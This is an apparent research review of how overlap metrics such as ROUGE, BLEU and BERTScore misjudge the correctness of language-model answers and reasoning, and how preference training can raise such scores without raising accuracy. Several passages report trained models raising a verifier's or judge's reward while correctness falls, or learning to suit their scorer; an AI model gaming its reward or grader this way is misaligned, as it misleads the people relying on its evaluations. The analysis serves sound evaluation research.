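| ROUGE-L | 55.4% | 23.2% | 35.7% | 27.7% |
| BERTScore | 56.2% | 51.9% | 57.2% | 30.9% |
| CAP | 77.7% | 59.7% | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. CAP, the researchers' own score, turns the reference and the candidate into full statements and uses a language model to estimate whether each follows from the other.

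ROUGE-L's 23% for paraphrases fits how it works, since a partial answer can repeat half of the reference word for word while a paraphrase may share almost no words with it. Ties also explain some of the low figures, because the benchmark counts a pair as correctly ordered only if the better answer scores strictly higher, and word-matching metrics often give two short answers exactly zero. BERTScore rarely produces ties, so its 31% in the last column means that it usually scored answers with false additions higher than answers with true ones.

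Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the answers, following a separate instruction for each class. People relabelled 1,638 of the 8,827 items (18.6%), and their labels agreed well with the intended ones (Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The eight classes are about equally common, which is unusual. Of 999 real GPT-4o answers that people labelled, only six were correct answers with false additions. The overall percentages therefore describe a harder task than scoring typical outputs.

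CAP had an advantage over the other scores because the researchers chose its settings on 1,000 further items from the same benchmark. But it beat BERTScore by more than 20 percentage points, which is probably too large a gap for the choice of settings to explain. CAP also has a serious weakness, since it ranked a correct answer with true additions above a partial answer only 16% of the time.

### ROUGE as a test of truth

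Some researchers have used an overlap score to decide whether an answer is true. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this practice in work on hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs. Researchers usually count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is at least 0.3. With equal weight on recall and precision, that score is twice the length of the longest common subsequence, divided by the combined length of the two texts.

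One question in the study asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The model gives the author and the year in a twelve-word sentence, which scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels it a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer longer than five words fails. Another question asks how many episodes a television season had. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

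To see how often such errors occur, three annotators labelled 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to questions from Google searches. In the table below, precision is the share of answers labelled as hallucinations that really were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers labelled as hallucinations.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 |
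| LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.736 | 0.957 |

ROUGE-L caught nearly all the wrong answers, but about 60% of the answers it flagged were right. One passage in the paper describes the opposite pattern, with high precision and many missed hallucinations. That passage is probably a mistake, because the table and the abstract both show the first pattern and the length effect is consistent with it.

The sample is a bigger concern, because the researchers selected answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. This makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers. The sample must also include many agreements, although an appendix describes it as consisting entirely of disagreements. If the two methods disagreed on every answer, exactly one of them would flag each wrong answer, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91. The paper doesn't give the proportion of agreements.

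The full datasets give a fairer picture, although the judge, rather than people, labeled the answers. The study reports AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. ROUGE-L reached 0.88 for answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for those from Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for BERTScore and 0.62 and 0.68 for BLEU. ROUGE-L therefore provides useful information about correctness on short factual questions, but a fixed threshold loses much of that information because the score also depends heavily on length.

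The study measured this dependence by using answer length alone to detect hallucinations. On Mistral's answers to the Google questions, length had an AUROC of 0.93 with ROUGE-L labels, higher than any of the six purpose-built detectors in the same comparison. With the judge's labels, its AUROC was only 0.63. Wrong answers do tend to be longer, so length is a modest clue. It looks like an excellent one with ROUGE-L labels because those labels largely reflect which answers are long.

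In a further test, the researchers repeated sentences within the answers, which made them longer without adding facts. After four repetitions, the AUROC for detecting hallucinations under ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Repetition pushes long answers below the ROUGE-L threshold, so a detector that reacts to length matches the labels more often and would appear to have improved, even though the answers were no more or less true.

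### Why system averages look better

A metric can rank systems well even if it measures the quality of single outputs poorly, as METEOR did in translation. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) notes the same gap for BLEU, whose correlation with human ratings is above 0.9 for systems translating into English but below 0.5 for individual segments. One explanation it offers is that a metric may separate bad output from the rest but not average output from good. Averaging over segments also has a large effect on the correlation.

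Suppose a correct program scores 0.04 higher on average than an incorrect one, while differences in wording, length and layout give the scores a standard deviation of 0.12. If about half the programs are correct, the standard deviation of correctness (counted as 0 or 1) is 0.5. The correlation across individual programs is then

$$r_{\text{item}}=\frac{0.04\times0.5}{\sqrt{(0.04\times0.5)^2+0.12^2}}\approx0.16$$

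which is the value that Naik found. Now average each model's scores over 257 problems, the number in Naik's MBPP set. The random part shrinks to 0.12/√257, or 0.0075. The pass rates of Naik's ten models on MBPP range from 1% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the correlation across models is

$$r_{\text{system}}=\frac{0.04\times0.26}{\sqrt{(0.04\times0.26)^2+0.0075^2}}\approx0.81$$

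The score is no better at recognizing a correct program than before, but averaging has removed most of the noise, and the models differ so much that even a weak signal ranks them roughly in order. The averages in Naik's MBPP table give almost the same result, a correlation of 0.83 between CodeBERTScore and pass rate.

On HumanEval, the same calculation gives 0.52 for all ten models, but 0.97 without StarChat2. One model with unusual outputs can therefore make a nearly perfect metric look mediocre. An outlier can also have the opposite effect. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that a system with very high or very low scores can inflate the correlation arbitrarily. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) attributes unstable metric rankings to the small number of systems that studies usually compare.

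### Comparing two similar systems

Telling whether preference training has improved a model is much harder than ranking ten unequal models. Suppose training raises a model's pass rate from 50% to 55%. In the example above, this adds only 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.002, to its average score. If the noise in the scores before and after training is independent, the random error in the difference between the two averages is about 0.011, about five times as large as the gain.

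More test problems would reduce the random error, but not the effect of a consistent change in style. If training adds 0.01 to every score by bringing the outputs' wording closer to the references, the average rises as much as it would if 25% more of the programs worked.

Studies of summarization show that overlap scores are much less reliable when the systems being compared score similarly. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found that new systems typically reported a gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points (on a 100-point scale) over earlier ones. For pairs of systems whose scores differed by less than that, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgements was close to zero. BERTScore also did much worse on similar systems than on the full set.

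Scoring systems on all 11,490 test articles, instead of the 100 that people had judged, made each metric's ranking almost perfectly repeatable but not necessarily correct. Small test sets were therefore not the main problem. The human rankings were uncertain, so a correlation near zero is an estimate and doesn't prove that small ROUGE gains are always meaningless.

Research on translation has similar findings. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes an annual competition in which the leading metrics correlated with human judgements at up to 0.9 across all systems, but some of the correlations were negative among the four best systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such studies, also cites evidence that metrics do not quantify improvements between systems well.

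For code, *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) estimated how large a difference in metric scores must be to be trustworthy. Developers rated how helpful short programs were, and the study compared these ratings with six metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR and CodeBLEU. There were too few real models for a statistical analysis, so the researchers created more by replacing some of a model's outputs with better or worse ones. On Python one-liners, no metric reliably showed which model people preferred if the scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100. On a set of very uniform programs for a card game, 2 points were enough. These thresholds concern human ratings, and they come from models whose style did not change systematically, as it can after preference training.

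### One model with two prompts

*The Illusion of Progress* includes a comparison similar to the one that matters after training, but it changed the prompt instead of the model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered the same questions twice, once with only an instruction to be brief and once with five examples of very short answers added. The table shows the percentage of correct answers according to ROUGE-L and the LLM judge, without and with the examples. NQ-Open is the set of Google questions, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SQuAD has longer, more complex questions.

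| Dataset | Model | Correct by ROUGE-L | Correct by LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | Llama | 24.2 → 28.1 | 43.2 → 29.2 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 7.8 → 20.9 | 39.0 → 35.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 20.2 → 22.0 | 25.0 → 18.3 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 5.8 → 16.0 | 25.3 → 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 58.8 → 63.7 | 71.1 → 69.4 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 29.0 → 53.8 | 64.8 → 69.7 |

ROUGE-L scores improve in all six rows, but the judge's scores decline in five of them. On NQ-Open, Mistral's accuracy appears to almost triple under ROUGE-L but falls slightly under the judge.

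The examples also narrow the gap between the two measures, from 31 to 15 percentage points for Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper attributes this to answers that match the references' format, and warns that some apparent gains may come from format rather than accuracy. The judge can also make errors, but the same judge graded both sets of answers.

The examples changed more than the format. Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions with the examples, up from 139 without them. Since refusals count as wrong, the extra ones could account for the entire 14-point drop in its score from the judge. Its ROUGE-L score rose 4 points on the same answers.

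## Can overlap scores tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning?

Overlap scores can often detect a missing step in a solution, but they are much less reliable at detecting a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it. Reasoning is also harder to judge than an answer, because a question with one right answer can usually be solved in many valid ways.

Suppose the task is to simplify 16/64, and the reference solution is "divide top and bottom by 16 , so 16 / 64 = 1 / 4 ." The scores below count every symbol as a token.

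| Solution | Valid? | ROUGE-L (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| "cancel the 6 on top and bottom , so 16 / 64 = 1 / 4 ." | no | 0.79 |
| "halve both numbers four times : 8 / 32 , 4 / 16 , 2 / 8 , 1 / 4 ." | yes | 0.37 |

Both solutions reach 1/4, so an answer checker would accept both. But striking out matching digits works here only by luck. The same trick turns 16/62 into 1/2, when its true value is about 1/4.

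A single bad step can also spoil a long solution. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, has a question about six people at a party with 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, for a total of 22, so 14 are left. The reference solution, which Golovneva, Chen and colleagues reprint in *ROSCOE* (2022), gets each group's total right but then adds an unexplained 3 (5 + 9 + 8 + 3 = 25), which leaves 11 sodas instead of 14.

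Five of the six steps are sound, and most of the text would match a correct solution. An overlap score adds up matches across the whole text, but a single unsound step makes the argument invalid. Here the unsound step is in the reference itself, so a model that reasoned correctly would lose a little overlap, and an answer checker would mark its answer of 14 wrong.

### Early tests with marked and planted errors

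The first broad tests date from 2022 and 2023 and used solutions from GPT-3-generation models. Golovneva and colleagues at Meta had five experts mark the errors in such solutions by type. They then measured how well ROUGE, BERTScore and their own suite of scores, ROSCOE, separated solutions with a given type of error from solutions without it.

Their measure was Somers' D, a rank correlation. Take every pair made up of one solution with the error and one without it, and let s be the score. Then

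$$D=P(s_{\text{clean}}>s_{\text{flawed}})-P(s_{\text{clean}}<s_{\text{flawed}})$$

A D of 1 means the clean solution always scores higher, 0 means the score doesn't help tell the two solutions apart, and a negative value means the flawed solution usually scores higher. Without ties, a D of 0.5 means the clean solution scores higher in 75% of the pairs.

Most of the study's comparisons measure overlap with the question, because the researchers wanted scores that work without a reference. Two of the datasets, GSM8K and e-SNLI, do have reference solutions. e-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another and why. For example, the fact that a woman is standing behind a child on a swing doesn't imply that she is the child's mother. The table shows D for overlap with the references, and the number of solutions with each error.

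| Error | GSM8K: solutions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | e-SNLI: solutions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Contradicts the question | 56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 15 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Faulty deduction | 57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 17 | −0.35 | −0.15 |

Both scores detect missing steps fairly well on both datasets, as expected, because an explanation that omits a step also omits its words. ROUGE-L helps detect faulty deductions on GSM8K, but on e-SNLI it tends to score explanations with faulty deductions higher than those without. The size of that reversal is uncertain because there are only 17 such faulty explanations.

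Overlap scores probably work well on GSM8K because most sound solutions pass through the same intermediate numbers, so a solution that departs from the reference often contains an error. Some of their apparent success at detecting faulty deductions may come from missing steps in the same solutions. In e-SNLI, a fuller explanation shares more words with the reference but also has more room for a faulty inference.

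Scoring reasoning by its worst step helps. One ROSCOE score compares each step with the most similar sentence in the question and in the reference, then bases the result on the step that matches both least well. With one embedding model, it reached 0.71 for faulty deductions on GSM8K and 0.90 for missing steps. This score also measures similarity, so part of ROUGE-L's weakness comes from pooling the whole text. However, these figures are the best from many variants and would probably be somewhat lower on new data.

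Golovneva and colleagues also planted errors in reference solutions. Half the solutions in this test were exact copies of the references, and the other half were copies with one kind of error added. The table shows D on a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Planted error | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Step negated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
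| Number changed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Steps shuffled | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Operation changed, such as + to − | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The near-perfect values come from an easy test. An exact copy of the reference gets the maximum score, so a metric can separate the two groups if the damage lowers the score by any amount. With real solutions, harmless differences from the reference can lower the score more than an error does, as in the car problem.

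Even in this test, ROUGE missed every changed operation. A likely reason is that common ROUGE software deletes symbols before comparing texts, so it treats "36 + 25" and "36 − 25" as identical. The researchers instead attribute the misses to ROUGE's insensitivity to small changes within a step, but this is less likely because ROUGE caught changed numbers, which are just as small.

A year later, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) tried to check the logic directly in *RECEVAL*. Their method splits each step into premises and a conclusion. It then uses a language model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, to estimate whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether it contradicts the question or an earlier step. A separate measure estimates how much each step helps predict the answer. For each measure, the solution's score is that of its weakest step.

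In their opening example, a model was asked what keeps the Moon in orbit around the Earth. It reasoned that the Moon is a kind of moon and the Earth is a kind of planet, "so the moon and earth are planets". It then said that gravity causes orbits and answered "Earth's gravity". The answer is correct, but the first conclusion is false and contributes nothing to it.

For the main test, Prasad and colleagues planted errors in the intermediate conclusions of human-written science explanations. They compared ROUGE-2 and BERTScore with their own measures, again using Somers' D.

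| Planted error | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | RECEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up content | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Negated step | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Swap | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Repeated step | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Repeated step, reworded | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The two overlap scores were almost useless at detecting negated steps and made-up content. The test did not use reference solutions, so the scores measured similarity to the facts in the question. The result therefore shows that repeating the question's words is a poor sign of valid reasoning, but it is only indirect evidence about overlap with a reference.

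RECEVAL did much worse on errors that models had made themselves. On the GSM8K solutions that Meta's experts had marked, its D for faulty deductions was 0.25, compared with 0.88 for planted negations. ROUGE-L scored higher on the same solutions, at 0.58, because it could compare them with reference solutions and RECEVAL could not. For simple arithmetic problems, then, even a crude comparison with a reference solution can detect invalid reasoning better than a purpose-built check that has no reference.

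### Expressions that look different but mean the same

Formal notation lets us check validity exactly. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for expressions about cause and effect in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*. In their notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that one observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes to bring X about. A storm is more likely when one observes a falling barometer, but not when someone forces the needle down, because that doesn't change the weather.

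Whether two expressions are equivalent depends on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. The graph determines when the rules of do-calculus allow each of three changes: adding or removing an observation, exchanging an intervention for an observation, and adding or removing an intervention. He and colleagues count two expressions as equivalent if each can be derived from the other using these rules and ordinary probability theory. Their program, DoVerifier, tries every permitted change to one expression, then every permitted change to the results, until it reaches the other expression or a depth limit.

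P(Y) and P(Y | X) look similar but are not equivalent in general. If Y is lung cancer and X is smoking, P(Y) is the rate of lung cancer in the whole population and P(Y | X) is the rate among smokers. The two expressions have a BERTScore of 0.91.

The opposite happens with these two expressions:

$$P(F\mid do(C),do(A),do(B),D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(F\mid do(B))$$

In He and colleagues' graph, interventions on A and C have no effect on F, and D gives no further information about F once B is set. The long expression therefore reduces to the short one. If every symbol counts as a token, the F1 for shared tokens is 0.60 for this equivalent pair and 0.80 for P(Y) and P(Y | X).

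He and colleagues then tested four small models on CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions with known graphs and reference expressions. The table gives each model's average BLEU score, followed by the share of its expressions that three methods accepted. The LLM judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Model | BLEU | Exact match | LLM judge | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
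| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Mistral comes third on BLEU and exact match but first on the formal check. More than a third of its expressions were correct but written differently from the reference. Most of the equivalences that DoVerifier found replaced an intervention with an observation, the form that CLadder's reference expressions use.

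BLEU is particularly erratic here. Gemma has the lowest average BLEU, 0.19, although 80% of its expressions match the reference exactly after the program standardizes the formatting. BLEU was presumably computed on the text as written, and many of these expressions are too short to contain several 4-grams.

The LLM judge made a different error. It accepted only 66% of Llama-Instruct's expressions, although 88% matched the reference exactly, so it must have rejected many exact matches. He and colleagues suspect that the causal graph in the judge's prompt distracted it.

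The formal check has limits too. The models drew the causal graphs as part of their answers, and a wrong graph could make a wrong expression pass. The check also covers only a single expression, not the argument around it. Some recent frontier models answer nearly all CLadder questions correctly, so the size of the gap in the table applies to these older, smaller models.

### Do the steps improve along with the answers?

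Training that rewards only the final answer does not directly reward valid reasoning. An invalid argument that happens to end in the right number gets the full reward, and GRPO reinforces the bad step along with the rest. Such training could still improve the steps indirectly, since sound reasoning reaches right answers more often.

*Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) examined this by training Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO on GSM8K. The study defined an error-free step in first-order logic, a formal language for statements and inferences, and used that definition to find errors in the model's reasoning. It distinguished coherence, meaning that the individual steps are free of such errors, from validity, meaning that the whole argument is logically sound.

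A solution can be coherent without being valid. Suppose the problem is to find what three adults and two children pay when tickets cost $8 and children pay half price. A model might write "3 + 2 = 5 people" and then "5 × 8 = 40 dollars". Both calculations are right and the second builds on the first, but the solution leaves out the children's discount, which brings the correct total to $32.

GRPO made the reasoning more coherent overall. The largest gains were on problems that the starting model got wrong and the trained model got right, which suggests that better steps and better answers were partly linked. But coherence also improved without the solutions necessarily becoming valid or correct, so more coherent steps are weak evidence that a model's arguments are sound. Larger models may behave differently, since the experiment covered only one model with half a billion parameters and one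 set of school problems.

In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure, in which an explanation doesn't imply the answer it should explain. They trained three models to explain multiple-choice questions in biology, law and medicine from PeerWise, a peer-learning platform. Their entailment score is a language model's estimate of the probability that an explanation implies the correct option.

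The starting models had learned from explanations written by undergraduates. Across 5,100 of their outputs, 48% to 85%, depending on the subject, were wordy and had an entailment score below 0.05. Between 12% and 37% contained none of the correct option's key content. In one biochemistry example, the starting model's explanation listed relevant facts without connecting them to the answer and scored 0.001. After training, the model gave a structured argument that scored 0.943.

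The researchers trained the model with DPO. For each of 500 questions, they sampled three explanations and ranked them by combining the entailment score with a second model's rating of their quality. The table shows results on the two biology test sets, each with 100 questions, before and after training. BLEU and BERTScore compare the outputs with the students' explanations.

| Test set | Model | BLEU | BERTScore | Entailment |
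|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.016 → 0.015 | 0.807 → 0.819 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| Cardiff | Qwen3-8B | 0.041 → 0.025 | 0.859 → 0.815 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| Cardiff | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.045 → 0.030 | 0.859 → 0.846 | 0.21 → 0.35 |
| Sydney | LLaMA-2-13B | 0.022 → 0.032 | 0.824 → 0.836 | 0.05 → 0.36 |
| Sydney | Qwen3-8B | 0.084 → 0.042 | 0.879 → 0.835 | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| Sydney | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.084 → 0.089 | 0.879 → 0.880 | 0.25 → 0.23 |

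Including the law questions, there are nine such comparisons. BLEU moved in the same direction as entailment in four of them and BERTScore in five, about as often as expected by chance. For Gemma on the Cardiff questions, BLEU fell by a third while entailment rose by two thirds. On the Sydney questions, both overlap scores rose slightly and entailment fell.

However, an explanation can entail the correct option without giving any valid reasoning, for example by merely stating that option. Bao and colleagues warn that training on the entailment score alone produces short snippets that repeat the answer, so they added the second rating.

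They also acknowledge that the same language model scored both the training pairs and the final results, so the trained models may have learned to suit that scorer. This can't explain the whole gain, because an earlier version of LLaMA-2, trained without any entailment signal, still went from 0.06 to 0.30 on the Cardiff questions. Its average generation time also fell from 20 seconds to under 7, which suggests that its explanations became much shorter. Some of the rise in entailment may therefore reflect brevity rather than better reasoning.

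## How can preference training raise overlap without producing more correct solutions?

Preference training makes high-reward outputs more common. If the reward favours the wording, length or layout of the reference solutions, the model's outputs become more similar to them and overlap scores rise, whether or not more answers are correct.

### How reward changes overlap and correctness

Rafailov and colleagues give an exact formula for the model that best satisfies the PPO objective. With λ = 1/β, its probability for output y is

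$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the starting model. As λ grows, the penalty for moving away from that model weakens and the reward counts for more. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}\log\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=r(x,y)-\mathbb E_\lambda[r]$$

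so an output becomes more likely if its reward is above the model's current average. Now let m(y) be the overlap score of output y. Mean overlap is the sum of π(y)m(y) over all outputs, and its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb E_\lambda[m]=\sum_y\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb E_\lambda[r]\big)m(y)=\operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(m,r)$$

This covariance is positive if outputs with above-average rewards also tend to have above-average overlap. The same steps work for correctness, c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

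$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\mathbb E_\lambda[c]=\operatorname{Cov}_\lambda(c,r)=a(1-a)\big(\bar r_{\text{right}}-\bar r_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Here *a* is the current accuracy, and the two r̄ terms are the average rewards of right and wrong answers. Both covariances are computed across outputs for a single question, then averaged over questions for a whole test set.

Overlap therefore rises whenever reference-like outputs get higher rewards, even if right and wrong answers get the same reward on average. If right answers get slightly lower rewards, perhaps because they are shorter, accuracy falls while overlap rises. Average reward increases in all these cases because the covariance of the reward with itself is its variance, which can't be negative.

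The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. It assumes that the model reaches the optimum and can adjust each output's probability separately, but in a neural network all outputs depend on the same parameters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a verifier that accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. In the ideal case, all accepted answers earn the same reward and keep their relative proportions, so accuracy can't fall. With shared parameters, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can grow. For example, if the verifier accepts 50% of outputs and a fifth of those are wrong, accuracy is 40%. If training raises acceptance to 60% but also raises the wrong share to two fifths, accuracy drops to 36%. In the paper's experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell.

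The covariances also apply only to the questions they are computed on. Scores on new test questions depend on how much of what the model learned in training carries over to them, so the result is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

### A worked example

Suppose a model writes some solutions in the style of the references and the rest in its own style, with these illustrative average overlap scores.

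| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's style | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Model's own style | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If accuracy is the same in both styles, mean overlap is 0.30 + 0.60s + 0.05a, where s is the share of outputs in the reference's style and a is accuracy.

| | Reference-style outputs | Accuracy | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Only style changes | 60% | 30% | 0.675 |
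| Only accuracy changes | 10% | 60% | 0.390 |
| Style changes, accuracy halves | 60% | 15% | 0.668 |

Doubling the accuracy raises the mean overlap by 0.015, as much as moving 2.5% of the outputs into the reference's style. The change of style alone raises it by 0.30, and halving the accuracy at the same time reduces that gain by less than 0.01.

A judge's slight preference for the reference's style is enough to cause such a shift. Moving from 10% to 60% multiplies the odds of that style by 13.5. In the ideal formula, a reward gap of d multiplies the odds by e^(d/β), so at β = 0.1, a common setting, this takes a gap of 0.26. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge with that gap picks the reference's style in 56% of comparisons between equally correct outputs. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the same judge would probably cause a smaller shift.

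### Reference solutions as preferred examples

Most research on style in preference training measures length, format or accuracy, not overlap with reference solutions. It can still show that training changes style, and from the formulas for the overlap scores we can infer how those changes are likely to affect the scores.

The most direct route is to use the reference solutions as the preferred answers. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derived the model that minimizes the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l:

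$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the preferred answers are reference solutions and the rejected ones are the starting model's own outputs, so that π_l equals π₀. With β = 1, the formula reduces to π_w, and the ideal trained model's outputs have the same distribution as the references. With a smaller β, phrases that are more common in the references than in the starting model's outputs become even more common in the trained model's outputs than in the references.

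DPO training doesn't always raise overlap with the references. Its loss depends on how the preferred answer's probability changes relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that this happens in practice and moves probability to outputs outside the training pairs, which may not resemble the references.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured how much of the contrast in such pairs is only style. They trained Llama models on synthetic texts about a set of documents, then built pairs in which the supplied answer was preferred and the model's own answer was rejected. An LLM judge found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct on QuALITY, which asks about long stories, and 85% were on AToKE, which tests facts that change over time. DPO therefore trained the models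 away from many correct answers that differed from the supplied ones only in style.

| Accuracy | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| DPO | 52.8% with the original settings, 56.5% at best | 73.8% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

Style-debiased DPO reverses the pairs that differ only in style and weights them to cancel the push towards the supplied answers' style. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the net push is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. Both methods used the same supplied answers, so the difference in accuracy comes mainly from how training treats style. The QuALITY improvement was consistent across three runs, while the AToKE figures come from a single run.

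Anand and colleagues' physics pairs could include reference solutions too, since GPT-4 ranked these along with the other answers.

### Length that moves towards the references

Preference training often makes outputs longer, which can raise overlap considerably if the starting model writes less than the references do. For example, if n-gram precisions stay the same, going from half the reference's length to four fifths of it more than doubles BLEU through the brevity penalty. METEOR and ROUGE recall also rise if the extra text contains more of the reference's words. Once outputs are longer than the references, extra length tends to lower BLEU and F1 scores but can't lower ROUGE recall.

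In DPO, part of the length effect comes from the algorithm. Its implicit reward sums over an output's tokens, so a long preferred answer contributes more terms than a short rejected one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long preferred answers and underestimates that of short ones. They also cite an analysis in which DPO-trained models wrote answers almost twice as long as those in their training data. Their remedy, SamPO, counts an equal number of tokens from each answer. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, gave less weight to the extra part of the longer answer, which made outputs 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's.

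*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the training data but substantially on the trained model's own outputs. Checking only the training pairs may therefore miss the link between length and reward.

GRPO with a learned reward can also make answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), it doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that corrects for length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the model did not need longer answers to improve.

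Not every method favours length. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found a length bias in models trained with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that averages over tokens. Two methods that use the numerical reward directly, rather than reducing it to a winner and a loser, showed no such trend.

### Headings, stock phrases and answer templates

A fixed layout adds matching tokens to every output. Suppose the reference for the car question also had 20 tokens of standard text, such as headings before the working and a set phrase after it. The correct solution that uses average speed would then score about 0.22 on ROUGE-L. If training added the same 20 tokens to that solution and changed nothing else, its score would rise to 0.70.

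Reward training can cause large changes in layout. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examines how these changes affect reported accuracy. Many grading programs look for the final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical markup, and may miss an answer stated in a sentence. Lyu took stored outputs from four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lyu graded the same outputs once with grading programs copied from public code and once with a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text.

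On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the public programs reported an average gain of 22.5 percentage points. The uniform program found a gain of 4.0, so 82% of the reported improvement came from changes in where the models wrote their answers. This figure was 77% when two language models read a sample of the responses and a third settled disagreements. Across a slightly wider set of models, the share of readable outputs with a boxed answer rose from 26.6% to 58.3%. If the references also contain boxed answers, this change would raise overlap too.

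The format gain depends on what the starting model already does. On free-form mathematics, 96% to 97% of readable outputs had a boxed answer both before and after training, and the gain was close to zero for graders that read only the box. The gain was also almost absent in a 32-billion-parameter model pair given a different kind of training.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change inside a model. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 13 points during GRPO training using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The features that strengthened most related to arithmetic operators, mathematical markup, paragraph breaks and new steps, while features for the objects and units in a problem weakened.

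Strengthening the first group of features in the starting model, without training it, raised the share of outputs with the expected answer tags from 9% to 60%, compared with 53% for the trained model. Strict accuracy, which requires both the right answer and the tags, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy that ignores the tags changed only modestly. The early part of training had mostly taught the model to present its answers in a form the grader could read.

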